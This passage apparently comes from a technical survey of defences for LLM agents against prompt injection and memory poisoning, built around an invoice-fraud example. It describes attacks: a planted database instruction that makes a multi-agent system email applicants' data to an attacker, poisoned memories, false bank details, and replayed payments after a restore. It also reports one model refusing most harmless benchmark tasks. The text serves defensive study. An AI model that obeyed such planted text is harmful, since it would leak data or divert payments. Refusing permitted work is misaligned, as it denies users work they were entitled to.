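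For invoices, the tests include a file that lists the open bills and the email address each vendor uses. SA-CUA can use this file to find the genuine sender and ignore a lookalike, even one that quotes the correct invoice number. But endorsing a sender does not endorse everything in the message. If an attacker has broken into Northgate's real mailbox, the address will match even though the new account is false.

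### Two parties who must agree

Checking a value against one source makes that source a target. Louck's design therefore requires at least two. It was made for agents that store notes and act on them later, but the rule applies to any untrusted value. Before a consequential action, code does the following:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, such as the account to pay.
2. If no untrusted item suggested that value, it allows the action.
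3. If at least two independent trusted parties support the value, it allows the action.
4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
5. Otherwise it refuses.

Untrusted items never count towards the required two. Ten emails about Northgate's new bank are no better than one, and a note that includes a claim of confirmation by the bank is still untrusted. The two-party rule is closer to separation of duty than to nonmalleable information flow, although Louck presents the design as an application of the latter. Cecchetti and colleagues' condition for nonmalleable information flow concerns who could read a value and doesn't require corroboration.

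Louck counts two parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different organisations or administrative domains, and share no source of data. The firm's internal records and a confirmation from the bank would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The code records each party's domain and does not count two parties from the same domain as independent.

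To test this, Louck let the attacker take over some of the trusted parties, using three models:

| What the attacker controls | Parties required | Attack success: simple count | Attack success: count by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two parties in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent parties | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The results follow almost directly from the rule, so they mainly confirm that the code counts correctly. The hard part is knowing whether two parties share a source, which Louck acknowledges as a remaining risk. The firm might check the new account against its supplier database and its accounting software, which come from different vendors. If both import bank details from a portal where suppliers edit their own entries, anyone with Northgate's password can change both. A call to the telephone number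 on file and a name check by the bank would be better.

The corroboration step is meant to help the agent complete more tasks. No attacks succeeded with or without the step, but when Louck removed it, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Requiring more parties to corroborate a value increases safety but also sends more requests to the user. Louck suggests requiring two parties for routine, reversible actions and more for large payments or changes to permissions.

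Step 2 depends on the code recognising that an untrusted item suggested the value. Louck's main tests gave the code this information, but some other tests relied on matching text, which an attacker could disguise. A model might also assemble an account number from fragments in several notes, and the code could miss the connection and allow the payment. The firm can avoid relying on step 2 by requiring corroboration for every change to a supplier's bank record, wherever the new number seems to come from.

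### When there is nothing to compare with

In one task from Seip and colleagues, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA fails because it has nothing to check the number against, while an ordinary agent completes the task because nobody had tampered with the page. Seip and colleagues conclude that no agent can complete such a task safely, since it requires acting on a value that is untrusted under the threat model.

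Suppose a firm receives a €600 invoice from a company it has never dealt with. The telephone number and website on the invoice come from the same sender as the account number, so they can't independently confirm it. The bank may confirm that the account belongs to the company named on the invoice, but a fraudster can register a company and open an account in its name.

The firm can at least check whether it owes the money. If nobody ordered anything and nothing arrived, the account number doesn't matter. If there was an order, the employee who placed it may have contact details from before the invoice arrived, which the firm can use to confirm the account number. The firm could also record each new supplier's account number when it places the first order, and check later invoices against it. That first number still comes from outside, however, and may be false if the fraudster approached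 the firm.

Louck's design sends such cases to the user. Louck leaves open how often routine actions have two independent sources. The user's approval doesn't supply the missing evidence, but the user can look for more evidence, ask to pay after delivery, or limit the first payment to an amount the firm can afford to lose. The agent should leave the bill unpaid until someone takes one of these steps.

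## Chains of agents and stored memory

A firm may divide its paperwork among several agents, so that one reads the mail, another keeps the ledger and a third makes payments. Agents also save notes for later runs. In both cases a value leaves the program that tagged it, and another program has to decide how far to trust it. CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its tags last for only one run.

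### Three CaMeL agents and a leaked database

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. An orchestrator receives the user's request and calls the other two as tools. The SQL agent can query a database, and the notification agent can send emails and Slack messages. Both treat the orchestrator as their user.

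The researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's planner wrote this program:

```
rows    = sql_agent("Get all the job applicants")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", rows)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
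```

CaMeL worked as designed in the orchestrator and the SQL agent. Neither planner received the planted instruction, and their programs were the same with or without it. But the last line put the summary, with the instruction still in it, into the notification agent's request. That agent's planner treated the whole message as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the attacker.

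Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for what happens when untrusted data crosses from one agent to another and the receiving agent treats it as trusted input. Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that have to hijack one of the agents directly. One such attack, OMNI-Leak, uses text in public data to try to make the SQL agent open a private database, and it failed in all five trials.

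The three agents had no policies about what data a tool call may contain. Policies inside the notification agent might not have helped much. A rule that only the user may name a recipient would have allowed the attacker's address, because that agent treated the address as coming from the user.

### When separate guarantees fail to combine

The leak was not a peculiarity of one task. CaMeL gives a single agent control-flow integrity: only trusted information shapes its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider agents arranged in a tree, where every agent except the top one has a single parent. They show that the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity if three conditions hold:

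1. The system has at least two agents.
2. At least one tool returns untrusted data.
3. Users can request ordinary combinations of steps. For every tool, some request makes the agent run it and report the result. For every two tools, some request makes the agent run one and then call the other with something based on the result. Other agents count as tools here.

The proof starts with the agent that holds the untrusted tool. If this agent has a child, a request can make it read the untrusted data and then base the child's instructions on that data. If it has a parent instead, the parent can call it once, receive the data, and call it again with instructions based on the data. In both cases, an agent's plan depends on untrusted data.

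This shows that at least one request exposes the system, though not necessarily every request. A firm could avoid the problem by never letting one agent's findings enter another's instructions, but that would rule out requests like "read the invoice and have it paid". The third condition describes requests of this kind, and they are the reason for having several agents.

### Where the label disappeared

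The applicants' data followed what Biba would call a transfer path:

database row → SQL agent → reply → orchestrator → message → notification agent → email

The row has low integrity, so by Biba's theorem the reply and the message should too. They were marked low inside the orchestrator, because CaMeL's interpreter tags anything built from a tool's output. But the notification agent received only plain text, without the tag, and gave it the high integrity level of a user's request. A high-integrity planner then read a low-integrity object, which Biba's strict policy forbids.

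Biba's theorem therefore covers chains of agents only if they all use the same labels. Here each agent kept its own labels, which were correct by that agent's rules. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the message was an unconstrained data item (UDI) that the notification agent accepted even though no certified procedure had checked it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes the same pattern for other controls, where a policy decision or a permit can be correct in the component that issues it and still fail because the next component drops the assumptions behind it.

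*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the single integrity level with a list of everyone whose information influenced an action. The agent may act only if each person on the list has permission to take that action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe this as a version of Biba's low-water mark, and it has the same drawback for invoices. Northgate has no permission to spend the firm's money, so a payment influenced by its bill would fail the test. Their proof assumes that the list is complete, so it would not hold under boundary laundering, which removes names from the list.

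### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension called multi-CaMeL, in which a parent calls a child with two arguments. The message contains instructions, and the child's planner reads it. The variables contain data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read. The last line of the orchestrator's program becomes:

```
notification_agent(message="Send the text in 'body' to Julie on Slack",
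                   variables={"body": summary})
```

The interpreter enforces the division by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. It also passes each variable's tags to the child, so a policy can still check where a value came from. The restriction on messages is enough for control-flow integrity because each child's plan then depends only on trusted text. Inserting the children's plans into the orchestrator's would, in principle, give one large plan that no attacker influenced. The protocol in effect withdraws part of the third condition above, because agents may still pass on what they find but not as instructions.

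To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four child agents in each environment and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were by far the easiest to hijack without CaMeL, at 36.1% and 24.6%. They were also the only models hijacked with CaMeL in each agent, at 0.5% and 0.4%. In that setup, about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering.

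A drop from nine successes to none is weak evidence by itself, and nobody adapted the attacks to the handoff between agents. An attacker who knows that one agent's summary becomes another's instructions would write text designed to survive summarization. The database leak and the argument about plans are better reasons to use the protocol.

The table shows completion rates with no attack, on the adapted AgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents.

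| Model | AgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
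| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. On the adapted AgentDojo, putting CaMeL in each agent lowers scores by 23.5 points on average, and adding the two channels lowers them by another 8.7. On AssetOpsBench the drops are 21.6 and 3.2 points. The two strongest models lose much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks there, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its scores are low. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with CaMeL, with or without the two channels.

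A task can be counted as complete even when it was done badly. In one task, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted Dora's page into the Slack agent's instructions, and the Slack agent sent the attacker's link to a third person. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and the researchers counted the task as complete. But the planner had written the feedback, including praise for a "clean design", before any model read the sites. The agent also invited Dora to Slack at an email address taken from her page, so anyone able to edit the page could have chosen who got the invitation.

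A chain of agents can also fail without an attacker. When a child agent in AssetOpsBench couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or other dates. The parent's program had been set in advance, so it continued with the wrong data. A ledger agent that returned last month's order instead of this month's would cause the same problem.

### One invoice, three agents

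Suppose the firm's orchestrator has a mail agent, a ledger agent that records bills and maintains supplier details, and a payment agent that runs the payment routine described earlier. The clerk asks for this week's invoices to be paid, and the inbox contains Northgate's bill and the attacker's notice.

| Step | CaMeL in each agent | Two channels |
|---|---|---|
| The mail agent reads both emails | It returns a summary: Northgate bills €4,200 and has a new bank account | It returns the same summary |
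| The orchestrator calls the ledger agent | The summary is part of the instructions | The instructions are "record the bill in `bill`", and `bill` hides the summary |
| The ledger agent's planner writes its program | It records the bill and changes Northgate's bank account | It only records the bill |
| The payment agent runs the payment routine | The routine finds the attacker's account in the record and sends €4,200 there | The routine finds Northgate's usual account and sends €4,200 there |

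In the middle column, all the routine's checks succeed because the ledger agent has already changed the account in the record. A chain of agents can therefore corrupt the trusted data that the last agent's checks rely on.

The two channels don't prevent every version of this attack. If the orchestrator's own program tells the ledger agent to store any new bank details, the attacker's account number will arrive in a variable and the ledger agent will store it. The number's tag still names the inbox as its source, so the firm needs a policy that rejects such a change. Giving the ledger agent no tool for changing bank accounts would be better still.

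### From Monday's email to Friday's payment

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove their result for child agents that start each call with no history. A child that kept its history could carry text from an old email into a new task, and agents with long-term memory are designed to do this.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a user preference may leak every invoice from then on. Yang and colleagues planted text in the result of a single tool call, then gave the agent ordinary tasks without interfering again. They could poison all five open-source memory systems they tested. Tailoring the text to each system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

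Louck lists three ways a saved note can lose its origin: the agent rewrites the text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items seem to confirm one another. By Friday, a note that reads "Northgate's account is now..." looks the same whether the clerk or the attacker supplied the number. Louck concludes that the glue code must label the note when saving it, according to the channel the text came through.

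Keeping the label is not enough if only the model reads it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant whose memory held details such as suppliers' bank accounts, and planted 150 false items per model. Without labels, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 93% (the open model Llama 4 Maverick) of cases. When the models could see a label on each memory but nothing enforced it, the rate fell to 1% or less for four models but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When code enforced the labels, the rate was zero for five models and about 5% for Llama, in every case because the simulated user approved a false value. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so the figures without enforcement probably understate the danger.

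Motwani also found that the low-water mark can damage good data. The assistant regularly merged its notes on each topic, and a merged note took the lowest trust level among its parts. An account number the user had given directly could therefore become untrusted because an email mentioned the same supplier, and untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. Careful models then asked the user again. Of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user under unenforced labels, 55 concerned something the user had already supplied. Never merging trusted notes with untrusted ones solved this. With that rule and enforced labels, the assistant needed one exchange with the user for each legitimate fact from outside, and then remembered the fact as the user's own statement.

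### Two ways to keep the label

*PerMIT* stores memory in blocks that nothing can edit, and labels each block by its source. Text from tools is untrusted, and so is any summary the reader makes of it. An untrusted value can become trusted only if the user, or a model standing in for the user, confirms that exact value for a named tool. The confirmation creates a new trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged. If the mail agent saved the attacker's notice on Monday, the planner would get only a handle to it on Friday. If the planner used that handle in a payment, the clerk would see the full account number and its source.

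PerMIT's designers proved two theorems about this. Under the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs, r₁ and r₂, with the same typed input, trusted memory and random choices but different untrusted content. Let D(r) be everything the system displays for confirmation during a run, including the decisions, and let B(r) be what the planner does. Then

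D(r₁) = D(r₂) ⇒ B(r₁) = B(r₂).

So an attacker can influence the planner only by changing something shown on the confirmation screen. The proof checker Lean verified both theorems for the single-user core. Both theorems assume correct source labels and accurate displays, and the first also assumes that the user's approvals are sound.

The approvals are broad, however, because each is tied to a value and a tool but not to the purpose, the date or the other values in the call. If the clerk confirms an account for one payment to Northgate, the agent may later use the same account to pay a different supplier without asking. In the firm's stricter payment routine, each approval covers only one payment.

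In the Trojan Hippo benchmark, a stored email later makes the agent send out private data. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against agents with no defence. Against *PerMIT*, none succeeded when a language model decided each confirmation, and at most 10% succeeded when the system approved every confirmation, so the confirmations explain only part of the protection. The deciding models also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests.

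PerMIT also lets users share memories. Once enough people have confirmed an entry (ten in the main simulations), others can use it without confirming it themselves. If each honest reviewer catches 60% of poisoned entries, the chance that a poisoned entry gets through is below 0.9% per attempt. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may.

*ClawMMU* attaches a label with four parts to each memory: who produced it, which tasks may use it, which sources it came from and what it may justify. It treats the model as an untrusted input, so anything the model writes stays at the lowest level until the owner approves it. Each value that matters in a tool call must come from a source with enough authority. This rule would stop Friday's payment because the account number comes from Monday's email. ClawMMU is an unimplemented design, and the paper offers an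 informal argument for its security but no proof or measurements.

### Restoring an old state

ClawMMU deals more fully with what happens when someone discovers a forgery. Suppose the clerk learns on Wednesday that Monday's notice was false and revokes it. Each source has a counter, and revoking the notice raises its counter from 0 to 1. Every memory derived from the notice recorded the old value, 0, so on Friday the mismatch shows that the memory is no longer valid. ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside the agent's saved states. If the agent crashes on Thursday and restarts from Tuesday's state, the false account number returns to memory, but the counter is still 1, so the mismatch still shows that the memory is invalid.

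*PerMIT* has no equivalent counter. Its first theorem covers an agent that starts with existing memory, provided every trusted item in that memory has a valid record of its confirmation. A restored backup could meet this condition and still cause harm. If the clerk confirmed the false account on Tuesday and deleted it on Wednesday, restoring Tuesday's backup would bring back both the account and the record of its confirmation.

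Revocation works only if the agent recorded its sources. At the end of each of Motwani's runs, the assistant tried to remove everything derived from the planted documents. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items it had saved remained, depending on the model, compared with none when labels were used. The labels applied to whole sessions, though, so removing a forged notice would also remove any genuine facts the assistant had saved in the same session.

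Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make it repeat a payment. In experiments described in *ACRFence* (2026), an agent restored to a state saved before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, but never did so in ten trials without a restore. An attacker who can crash the agent just after it pays can exploit this, because the agent sends the second payment with a new reference number, so it doesn't look like a duplicate. The agent can also reuse single-use approvals, because it has no memory of having used them. Few researchers have studied the problem. Of the 435 works on agents with lasting memory surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 provide any way to roll back. The payment routine for Northgate would refuse the second €4,200 payment as long as the ledger and the list of used approvals are stored outside the state that the agent restores.

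## What the separation costs in completed tasks and computing

An agent that keeps strangers' text away from its planner can't finish every task that an ordinary agent can, and it usually needs more computing for the tasks it does finish. The loss varies widely between tasks. The agent can still pay Northgate for 300 boxes at a price the firm has on file, but it may be unable to carry out a request to "do whatever the supplier's email asks".

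### Sorting tasks by what the planner has to see

Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, sort tasks by whether the planner has to see data before it can choose its tool calls. Let D be the set of possible states of the inbox, the records and everything else the tools can read. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task in state d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

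⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Any other task is data-dependent. This definition is narrow because a tool call can name a variable instead of a value, so "send VAR1 to the manager" counts as the same call whatever VAR1 contains. An email that only supplies the amount of a planned payment therefore doesn't make the task data-dependent. Data-independent tasks fall into two kinds, depending on whether they need a reader to process the text. The table shows how Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks.

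| Kind of task | Example | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a reader | Send the colleague a summary of them | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

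About 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, meaning that something in the untrusted text has to affect which calls the agent makes. Most of these are in banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues expect FIDES to complete every data-independent task if its model is good enough, since the planner never needs to know what the variables contain. For a data-dependent task, the designer can show the planner an untrusted answer, have it write every branch in advance, or ask the user. If the planner sees the answer, the policy may then block a payment. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. When FIDES reads the file, its context loses integrity and the policy blocks the transfer, as its designers intended.

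"Pay Northgate for the 300 boxes" is data-independent, because the firm's records contain everything the planner needs. "Pay the invoices that came in this week" is data-dependent, because the number of payments depends on the inbox. CaMeL can still handle that request with a loop, since the planner can write the possible steps for each invoice in advance. It can't do this for "deal with Northgate's email", because the steps depend on the email's contents.

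*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classification, in which a request can specify everything, leave some values open, or leave the action itself open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". In its tests, AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 64% and 43% for the other two groups. The tasks that separation handles worst are therefore also those where an ordinary agent is most vulnerable to attack, so a firm can't safely avoid the drawbacks of separation by leaving those tasks unprotected.

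### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in its original results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

AgentDojo suits a planner that commits to a program in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for the benchmark resemble one another because the tasks are simple and reuse the same patterns of tool calls. The seven-point loss is therefore a fair estimate for routine office tasks with a strong model, but it is probably too low for more varied work.

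The FIDES results need more careful reading because Costa and colleagues' headline figure compares two protected agents. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks. Under those checks, an ordinary agent loses most of its tools as soon as it reads something untrusted. The table below gives completion rates without attacks, and its last column is a simple average over the four environments.

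| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES would have lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points. Roughly 24 of those points were lost before any policy blocked anything, because GPT-4o handled variables badly. It confused their names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the integrity of its context. A better model can recover much of this loss. In travel, where only a tenth of the tasks are data-dependent, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Costa and colleagues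 tested FIDES without the typed answers that would let it complete more data-dependent tasks, so the table may overstate how many tasks the full design would lose.

The travel column also shows how much the policy matters. The ordinary agent lost no tasks to the checks there, because the policy let it use most travel tools after reading untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. A firm that classes fewer actions as consequential will lose fewer tasks.

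### Later tests of the same designs

Xu and colleagues also measured CaMeL's task completion and token use on their 15 open models. Without attacks, it completed 24.9% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 59.4% for the undefended agents. CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per run, 3.3 times the undefended agents' 28,000. That ratio isn't far from the 2025 figure, but many of CaMeL's runs failed. Under attack, CaMeL used about six times as many tokens as the undefended agents for each task it completed, partly because it allows up to ten rounds of repairs for a program that won't run, and each round adds model calls.

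Users would also notice the delay. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that, on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent. That hardly matters when an agent pays invoices overnight, but it would annoy a clerk waiting for an answer.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall. On four of the models, however, agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence.

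The worst result for CaMeL comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks reward an agent for sticking to its first plan, since by their count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require it to change that plan. Their count is lower than Costa and colleagues' count of data-dependent tasks because a task can depend on data without requiring a change of plan. For example, an agent asked to pay the bill in a certain file can plan in advance to read the file and then send money, even though the file determines the payment.

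All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require replanning. They involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the user to log in first. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. With CaMeL, none of the three models completed any tasks. They completed between 7% and 25% with Progent, and between 30% and 37% with DRIFT, which also plans in advance but uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

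Li and colleagues chose tasks that no fixed plan could complete, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't measure how much of a firm's own work it would fail. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way to finish a blocked task. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that means little because it completed no tasks. Still, the result shows that a design can lose seven points on one set of tasks and fail every task in another, so a firm should count its own data-dependent tasks before trusting any published average.

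A design that chooses each step after seeing the last result can do better. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the FIDES approach to web browsers. Website operators label the parts of each page that outsiders can write, and the agent hides those parts from its planner. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of 56 tasks across 28 simulated websites, depending on the model. The simulated sites were correctly labeled throughout, so the agent didn't have to guess which parts of a page it could trust.

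### The SA-CUA experiment

SA-CUA has to make that guess from the structure of the screen. Seip and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent that operates a computer through screenshots, and with the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues adapted to screens. Each agent worked in a virtual Ubuntu computer and had at most 50 steps. Code then checked the state of the machine and its applications to determine whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether the attack had succeeded. The planner was either GPT-5.6-Luna or the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

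They used five sets of tasks:

- **Avoidable injections (42 tasks).** The agent has to comment on or react to a post, which it can do without reading the injection.
- **Interleaved injections (65 tasks).** The injection poses as a step in the task. In one, a guide to installing some software tells the reader to delete a login key first.
- **False values (78 tasks).** These are the substitution attacks described earlier, such as the lookalike senders.
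- **Desktop tasks (36) and web tasks (99).** These contain no attacks and measure only how much ordinary work the agent can do.

The results for GPT-5.6-Luna come first in each cell, with Qwen3.8-27B in brackets. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or the adapted CaMeL.

| Tasks | Attack success: ordinary agent | Completion: ordinary agent | Completion: adapted CaMeL | Completion: SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
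| Avoidable injections | 7.1% (4.8%) | 97.6% (81.7%) | 73.8% (61.1%) | 100.0% (88.9%) |
| Interleaved injections | 38.5% (46.2%) | 98.5% (95.4%) | 27.7% (18.5%) | 81.5% (86.2%) |
| False values | 38.5% (43.6%) | 60.3% (53.4%) | 29.5% (18.8%) | 69.2% (50.9%) |
| Desktop, no attack | – | 58.3% (58.3%) | 8.3% (8.3%) | 38.9% (30.6%) |
| Web, no attack | – | 91.9% (90.9%) | 19.2% (9.1%) | 49.5% (50.5%) |

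GPT-5.6-Luna ran each task once. Qwen ran the tasks with attacks three times, and a task counts toward its attack success rate if the attack worked in any of the three runs.

On the interleaved tasks, SA-CUA's completion rate was 17 points lower than the ordinary agent's, but it completed more tasks safely. The ordinary agent completed 64 of the 65 tasks but also carried out the attacker's goal in 25, so it completed at most 40 safely. SA-CUA completed 53, all without harm. When the attacker supplied false values, GPT-5.6-Luna completed more tasks with SA-CUA than without it, because an agent that accepts a false value usually can't finish the user's task.

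The main drawback of the separation is that the agent completes fewer tasks even when nobody attacks it. On the web tasks, completion fell from 91 of 99 to 49. Some tasks failed because they depend on untrusted information that the agent can't verify. Others failed because SA-CUA masked too much of the screen. For example, the agent couldn't find the buttons for sorting flights by price or cancelling a calendar event. Better unmasking rules should let the agent complete some of the tasks in this second group, so the 42-task loss is partly due to this implementation.

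When the user's instruction in an interleaved task named both the procedure and the value, SA-CUA completed 100% of the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 99% with Qwen, about the same as the ordinary agent. When the instruction only described what the user wanted, these rates fell to 62% and 83%. If a request is too vague, SA-CUA flags it and asks the user for a better one. An invoice agent should therefore work much better with "pay Northgate for the 300 boxes, at the usual account" than with "handle the post".

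The results are less encouraging for a firm that works through a mail program. In the tasks with false values, SA-CUA with GPT-5.6-Luna completed all the Reddit tasks but only 36% of those in the mail program Thunderbird. With Qwen, it completed 8% of the Thunderbird tasks. Some Thunderbird tasks involve collecting several invoices, downloading the files and writing a message, which takes many steps when the planner can't see most of the mailbox. An agent with proper email and payment tools would avoid much of this trouble.

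Seip and colleagues also measured which parts of SA-CUA caused the losses. In a single run with Qwen, they removed the tools for verifying values, let the planner see the reader's typed answers, and stopped blocking clicks in untrusted regions. Completion of the interleaved tasks rose from 80.0% to 98.5%, while attack success rose from zero to 1.5%. In attacks that used false values, attack success rose to 3.8% and completion fell by about five points. Completion also fell on both sets of tasks without attacks. Hiding the attacker's text seems to provide most of the protection against the attacks tested, while the verification tools sometimes prevent the agent from finishing tasks and sometimes help it. An attacker who knew about the weaker version could concentrate on false values, so the small increases in attack success don't show that the checks are unnecessary.

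In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA's planner used 580,000 tokens on average, 7.5 times as many as the ordinary agent. About 73% of those tokens were a fixed set of instructions that the program resends at every step. If the model provider charges less for repeated text, as many do, the ratio falls to 4.2. A model trained to work with masked screens might not need such long instructions. These averages leave out failed runs, and Seip and colleagues note that runs in which the planner runs out of turns use even more tokens. The adapted CaMeL used about a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary agent, but it succeeded on too few tasks for the average to be very informative.

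### A break-even estimate

These results allow a rough estimate of when the protection is worth its price. Let q be the share of tasks that contain an attack, and s the share of those attacks that succeed against an unprotected agent. Let H be the harm from one success, V the value of one completed task, and Δ the fall in completion. If separation stops every attack, it pays when

q × s × H > Δ × V.

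For GPT-5.6-Luna, Δ is 0.919 − 0.495 = 0.424 and s is 0.385, so the condition becomes

q × (H / V) > 0.424 / 0.385 ≈ 1.1.

The loss comes from the 99 web tasks without attacks and the attack success rate from the 65 interleaved tasks, so nobody has measured this trade-off on a single set of tasks. The threshold would be 0.5 with the smaller loss on the desktop tasks, and 0.9 with Qwen's results on the web and interleaved tasks.

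Suppose the agent saves the clerk ten minutes, worth €5, on each invoice it pays. A diverted Northgate payment costs €4,200, or 840 times as much. Separation is then worthwhile if more than about one task in 760 contains an attack as effective as those in the experiment. If the agent only sorts newsletters, and a mistake costs about as much as a task is worth, the left side of the condition can't exceed 1, so separation wouldn't be worthwhile even if every task contained an attack.

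It is hard to know how many tasks contain attacks. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which deals with defences for stored memory, stresses that agents rarely meet hostile text but bear the overhead of their defences all the time. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. At that rate, a successful attack would have to cost about 86,000 times the value of a task to justify separation. But an injection on a web page reaches only the agents that happen to visit it, whereas a fraudster can choose firms that pay large invoices and email them directly. Attackers would also send more such emails if they learned that many firms had left their agents unprotected.

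The formula leaves out computing costs, which belong on the right-hand side. It also values a lost task at only the clerk's time, which is too low if the agent reports a failed task as done. It uses only average losses, but a small firm might not survive one very large diverted payment. A limit on payments would reduce H directly, often at less cost than separation.

A firm gets a better answer by applying the formula to each kind of task. For precise requests with trusted values, Δ is close to zero, and the main drawbacks of separation are the extra tokens and time. For requests that leave the action open, Δ may be close to one. The firm could give the first kind to a separated agent and leave the second to the clerk.

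### Whether better models make separation unnecessary

The threshold rises sharply if the model itself resists most attacks. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten of Seip and colleagues' hard attacks and also completed all ten tasks without separation. If s is 0.01, as Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5.1 with 15 attempts, the threshold for SA-CUA, with its 42-point loss, rises from 1.1 to 42. For the €4,200 invoice, separation would then be worthwhile only if more than one task in 20 contained an attack. With CaMeL's seven-point loss on AgentDojo, it would be worthwhile at about one in 120.

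Li and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks without attacks, far more than any of the designs that restrict the agent's tools. Attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. They conclude that such training may be a more practical defence than restricting tools.

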